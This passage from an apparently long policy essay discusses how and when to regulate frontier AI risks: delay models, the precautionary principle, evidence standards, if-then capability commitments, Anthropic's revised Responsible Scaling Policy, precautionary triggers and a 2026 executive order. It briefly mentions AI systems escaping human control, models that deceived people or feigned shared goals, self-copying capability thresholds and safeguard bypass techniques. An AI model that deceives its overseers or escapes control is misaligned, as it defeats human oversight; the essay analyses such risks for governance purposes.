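Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly depends on both laboratory-style learning and adoption that is hard to reverse. Gans mostly considers familiar harms, such as misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity threats, many of which appear only in use. For example, AISI could measure attacks on simulated networks, but the use of ARTEX against real organisations showed how often such attacks succeed in practice. His argument for speed is much weaker for biological weapons, because learning about the harm through use could involve an epidemic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI-driven research could bring hard-to-reverse decisions too quickly for trial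 and error.

A third model concerns AI systems escaping human control rather than misuse, but its reasoning about delay is useful here. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026, a different economist from Gans) examines two promises that a regulator might make together. One is a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe. The other is a deadline, so that no milestone in AI development arrives more than a year late and a rival can't take the lead.

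In Gan's scenario, the final model without safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Getting below the ceiling requires halving the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows one more year, so the laboratory has 30 months for both safety research and development.

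If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule lets a laboratory keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, a laboratory can keep both by working only on safety for a year and then following its original development path. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the scenario's standard full-speed case, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Between 57% and 69%, the model doesn't show whether a laboratory can keep both promises. The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario's main figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

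Gan also finds that slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating each dangerous model. The best time to pause is normally at the start, but it moves to month 9 if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Delay also helps against misuse only to the extent that people use the extra time, as the uneven results of Project Glasswing showed.

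### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the science is settled, and it has a weak and a strong version. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The readiness formula is compatible with this version because it counts costs and doesn't require certainty. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

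Taken literally, the strong version sets the cost of being early, e, to zero. The fraction e/(e + l) is then also zero, so a mitigation should be ready as soon as there is any chance of the danger.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule gives no guidance, because precautions create risks too. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects, but others die of the disease it would have treated. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Applied consistently, the strong principle forbids both the activity and the ban on it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid risks and overlook less vivid ones.

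Sunstein's objection applies well to AI safeguards. The broad filters on Fable 5, for example, hindered vaccine developers as well as potential attackers. A ban on open-weight models might prevent an epidemic, or it might slow the response to one. Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It gives special weight to the worst case, as long as regulators also count the precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates. Biological misuse plausibly qualifies, but most cyber attacks don't, because they are frequent enough to measure and much of their damage can be repaired.

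### How much evidence a rule needs

In a 2024 online article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. The same 17 researchers and three others wrote a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which also argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

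*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticised the online article several months before the *Science* article appeared. It objects to a high standard of evidence rather than to evidence itself, and argues that such a standard systematically neglects some risks because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are difficult to study. Dangers without a precedent are especially easy to miss. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a reassuring record of nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

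They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They note that five of the online article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. The website later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The disclosure complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

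The most useful part of the critique is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

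The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and his colleagues applied their high standard only to highly committal policy, and most of the 15 goals require developers only to document and disclose. Under the readiness formula, such rules should come early because having them in place a month too soon does little harm. They also improve every later estimate of the arrival date.

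However, Casper and colleagues understate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is probably right for a form that a large company fills in once. An outside risk assessment takes much more work, and a long list of such procedures could be as wasteful as Amodei found parts of Anthropic's own safety policy to be. A legislator should therefore ask what decision the evidence from each rule would change. Incident reports easily meet that test, because without them nobody can tell how often attackers use a model successfully.

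## Commitments that tie safeguards to measured capability

People who can't agree on a forecast may still agree on a rule, such as restricting any model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. This kind of rule is called an if-then commitment, and it depends on a capability instead of a date. If a model reaches the capability, its developer must hold it back until a stated safeguard is in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

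### How the promise works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that advises people on making chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Until the developer could meet these conditions, it should not release or even keep the model.

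Someone who expects models to reach the capability that triggers safeguards next year and someone who expects they never will can both accept this kind of commitment, because the first expects it to bring in safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. The commitment also specifies what a developer's staff should build and what they should test for.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to stop people with modest resources from misusing a model to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI rated the risk of its models from "low" to "critical". It promised to release only models rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any still rated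 "critical" with them. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy listed dangerous capabilities but did not say which safeguard each one required.

Karnofsky thought governments might be able to turn proven commitments into law about two years later. He was partly right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. But the two American laws mostly require developers to publish the kind of document they were already writing, and developers still choose their own thresholds.

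### Where the promise can fail

A capability threshold may be too vague to test. Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold was a capability that would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Karnofsky's version is more specific, but fully testing it would require volunteers to make and release a real weapon. He therefore suggests having volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, or having a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat to show where advice helps most. Developers mostly use written questions, which are cheaper and deliberately easier than the real task.

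A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, provided that the testers drew out its full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for doing so, such as letting the model reason step by step. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests and it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low.

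The warning may also be too short. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, which means training computation adjusted for better algorithms. At the growth rates in Amodei's Senate testimony, about sixfold to twentyfold a year, that gives 7 to 12 months of warning. This would be far too short for replacing a hospital's unsupported computers, though it would have been roughly enough for Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 classifiers, access controls and monitoring in October 2024, when its staff were already building them, and applied the safeguards seven months later (Anthropic, 2026).

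Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin that same October. It acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. An if-then commitment therefore doesn't fully avoid forecasting. Unless a safeguard is very quick to apply, someone has to estimate how fast models are improving to know when to start building it.

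A company can also change its own commitments. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone or for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a technique for bypassing safeguards than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard for this reason or because it couldn't meet the old one in time.

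The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had made their commitments several years ago. It argues that a rule written in 2020 would have required a pause if models deceived people or pretended to share their goals, and that models have since done these things or come close, but developers haven't paused. Following such earlier rules would stop developers from moving the threshold each time a model approaches it. But thresholds written early can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic decided in 2024 that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the company had first named, didn't require ASL-3. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer changed a threshold to correct a mistake or to avoid keeping a commitment.

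### Precautionary triggers in practice

Since 2025, developers have often handled ambiguous test results with a precautionary trigger, meaning they apply a safeguard when they can't rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for four prominent models.

| Date | Model | What the company concluded | What it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out serious help with biological or similar weapons | Classifiers for dangerous requests and better protection of the weights |
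| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology, as a precaution | Training to refuse, constant monitoring and account bans |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" in cyber operations, as a precaution | Automated monitoring, with advanced functions for vetted users |
| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | It could not rule out "Critical" in cyber operations, and later gave that rating | Cyber safeguards on the released model |

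The evidence for Claude Opus 4 included one of Anthropic's small planning trials. People using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but their plans still had serious gaps. OpenAI had even less evidence for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

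Later evidence hasn't settled either case. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise, and in September 2026 Anthropic still said only that a much newer model "may" have crossed the same threshold.

The cyber cases became clearer much sooner. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. Two months later, its successor GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. This suggests that OpenAI's safeguards were at most a few months early, though it doesn't show that the earlier model could have completed the attack.

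With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite "Critical" rating in less than a month. AISI's Zero Energy results later supported the rating, at least for targets that are not fully hardened. OpenAI's 2023 policy barred it from releasing a model that was still above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that policy with one that allows the release of more dangerous models if their safeguards are good enough. Whether releasing Astra would have broken the 2023 policy depends on how OpenAI would have rated the model with its safeguards on.

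In biology, by contrast, the doubt about Claude Opus 4 has lasted more than a year and a half. If no available test can show that a new model is safe, a precautionary trigger will apply to every future model and will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Applying a narrow classifier to every model is tolerable, and Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but a filter as broad as the one that initially cut biologists off from Fable 5 is much harder to accept.

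### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The original version of Anthropic's policy went further than any of these safeguards by committing the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 dropped this commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

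Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said that ambiguous tests had weakened its case for industry-wide rules, and that Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness. The safeguards it had sketched for future models might also be impossible for a single company to implement, it said, citing as an example a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

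The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For more dangerous capabilities, most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it calls non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The policy requires outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances, but not for the models Anthropic had in February.

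The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation seems likely. In April, for instance, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within weeks. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may also pause whenever it thinks it should, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

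Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make only the safety efforts that don't interfere with its business. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But companies have reason to bind themselves when they expect to want to break a promise later. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point.

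Anthropic's argument about competition is still serious. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early commitments could include an "escape clause" for when a less careful rival was close to building a better model, and OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview two months after dropping its promise, which shows that a company can act cautiously without one. But a company with an escape clause judges for itself how close its rivals are, and it earns more if it decides that they are close.

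Competition doesn't explain every change. In version 3.3, released in May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revised threshold is probably the stricter definition of CB-2 that appeared in Anthropic's August report. If so, Anthropic raised the threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

### Executive Order 14409

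A government can apply the same rule to every developer within its reach, so none of them has to pause alone. The United States took a small step in this direction on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires several agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review.

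A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" early access to help protect critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days is usually enough for maintainers to write a patch, but not for organisations to install even half of their most urgent patches. The draft's 90 days would have been enough for both.

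The order sets a threshold but ties no safeguard to it. Once a model qualifies, the government may learn what it can do, but officials gain no power to demand protections or delay the release. The tests cover only cyber operations, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. Because the tests are classified, developers can't easily plan their safeguards around the threshold, as Karnofsky hoped they would. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the order sets no standard or deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies, and leaves developers little means of challenging the result. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.

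Ten days later, officials bypassed this process by using export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government also blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model that month, and lifted both restrictions at the end of June. They worry that a developer that finds a dangerous biological capability might now hesitate to tell the government, because it can't predict how officials will respond. That hesitation would be a serious problem for any voluntary system, because such systems depend on companies reporting problems with their own products.

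### Power to block a release

The law that Amodei proposed the same month would attach legal consequences to crossing a threshold. Models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm could be blocked from release, and fines would rise with repeated violations. Each large developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Congress could override state laws on these risks only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the proposal.

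The proposal is consistent with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, since a law could impose on everyone the limits that Anthropic says it can't accept alone. But the zone of ambiguity would remain, because regulators would have to decide whether a model poses a "significant risk", and Anthropic's experts have struggled for more than a year to answer a similar question about biology. The law's effect would therefore depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If officials had to show that a model was dangerous, they could probably have blocked nothing on biological grounds so far, but they might have been able to block most of the leading models since Claude Opus 4 if the developers had to show that their models were safe.

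Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that White House adviser Kevin Hassett publicly favoured the second approach, comparing it to safety trials for new drugs. They think such licensing could stifle innovation. In July they considered a major AI law unlikely in 2026 and urged the government to prepare without waiting for one.

### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding whether to use it. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee such a powerful technology, and that capable institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write good ones quickly.

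They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government and independent testing, better security for model weights, and higher pay for technical experts in government. Some of these measures would cost companies very little. They say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months.

They also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers. The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure excludes earlier research, but the run would have fallen well below the bill's threshold. A rough calculation from the model's published size and training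 data gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the threshold of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's proposal.

The proposal, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, calls for governments to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for, because so much is at stake. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any expense. It is more convincing for specific, cheap measures such as the reporting rule.

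Some critics fear that governments would use the new capacity too readily. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because of this concern. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but doubts that the powers they propose are as harmless as they suggest, because a determined government can stretch a power well beyond its intended purpose.

The opposite danger is that nobody uses the capacity. Bullock (2026) acknowledges that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and a reader commenting on his article calls this the harder problem. Officials could keep collecting reports while each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last. They could also lose the capacity before they need it. The Biden reporting rule never took effect, because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind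 it.

Winter and Bullock include if-then rules among their flexible options, so a government could combine the two approaches. Crossing a threshold could require the government to make a decision instead of imposing a particular safeguard. For example, when a model passed a published test, an agency might have 30 days to announce whether it would act and why. Such a test could be cruder than one that triggers automatic restrictions, since a false alarm would only take up some of the agency's time. The agency could still decide wrongly, but it would have to defend its decision in public.
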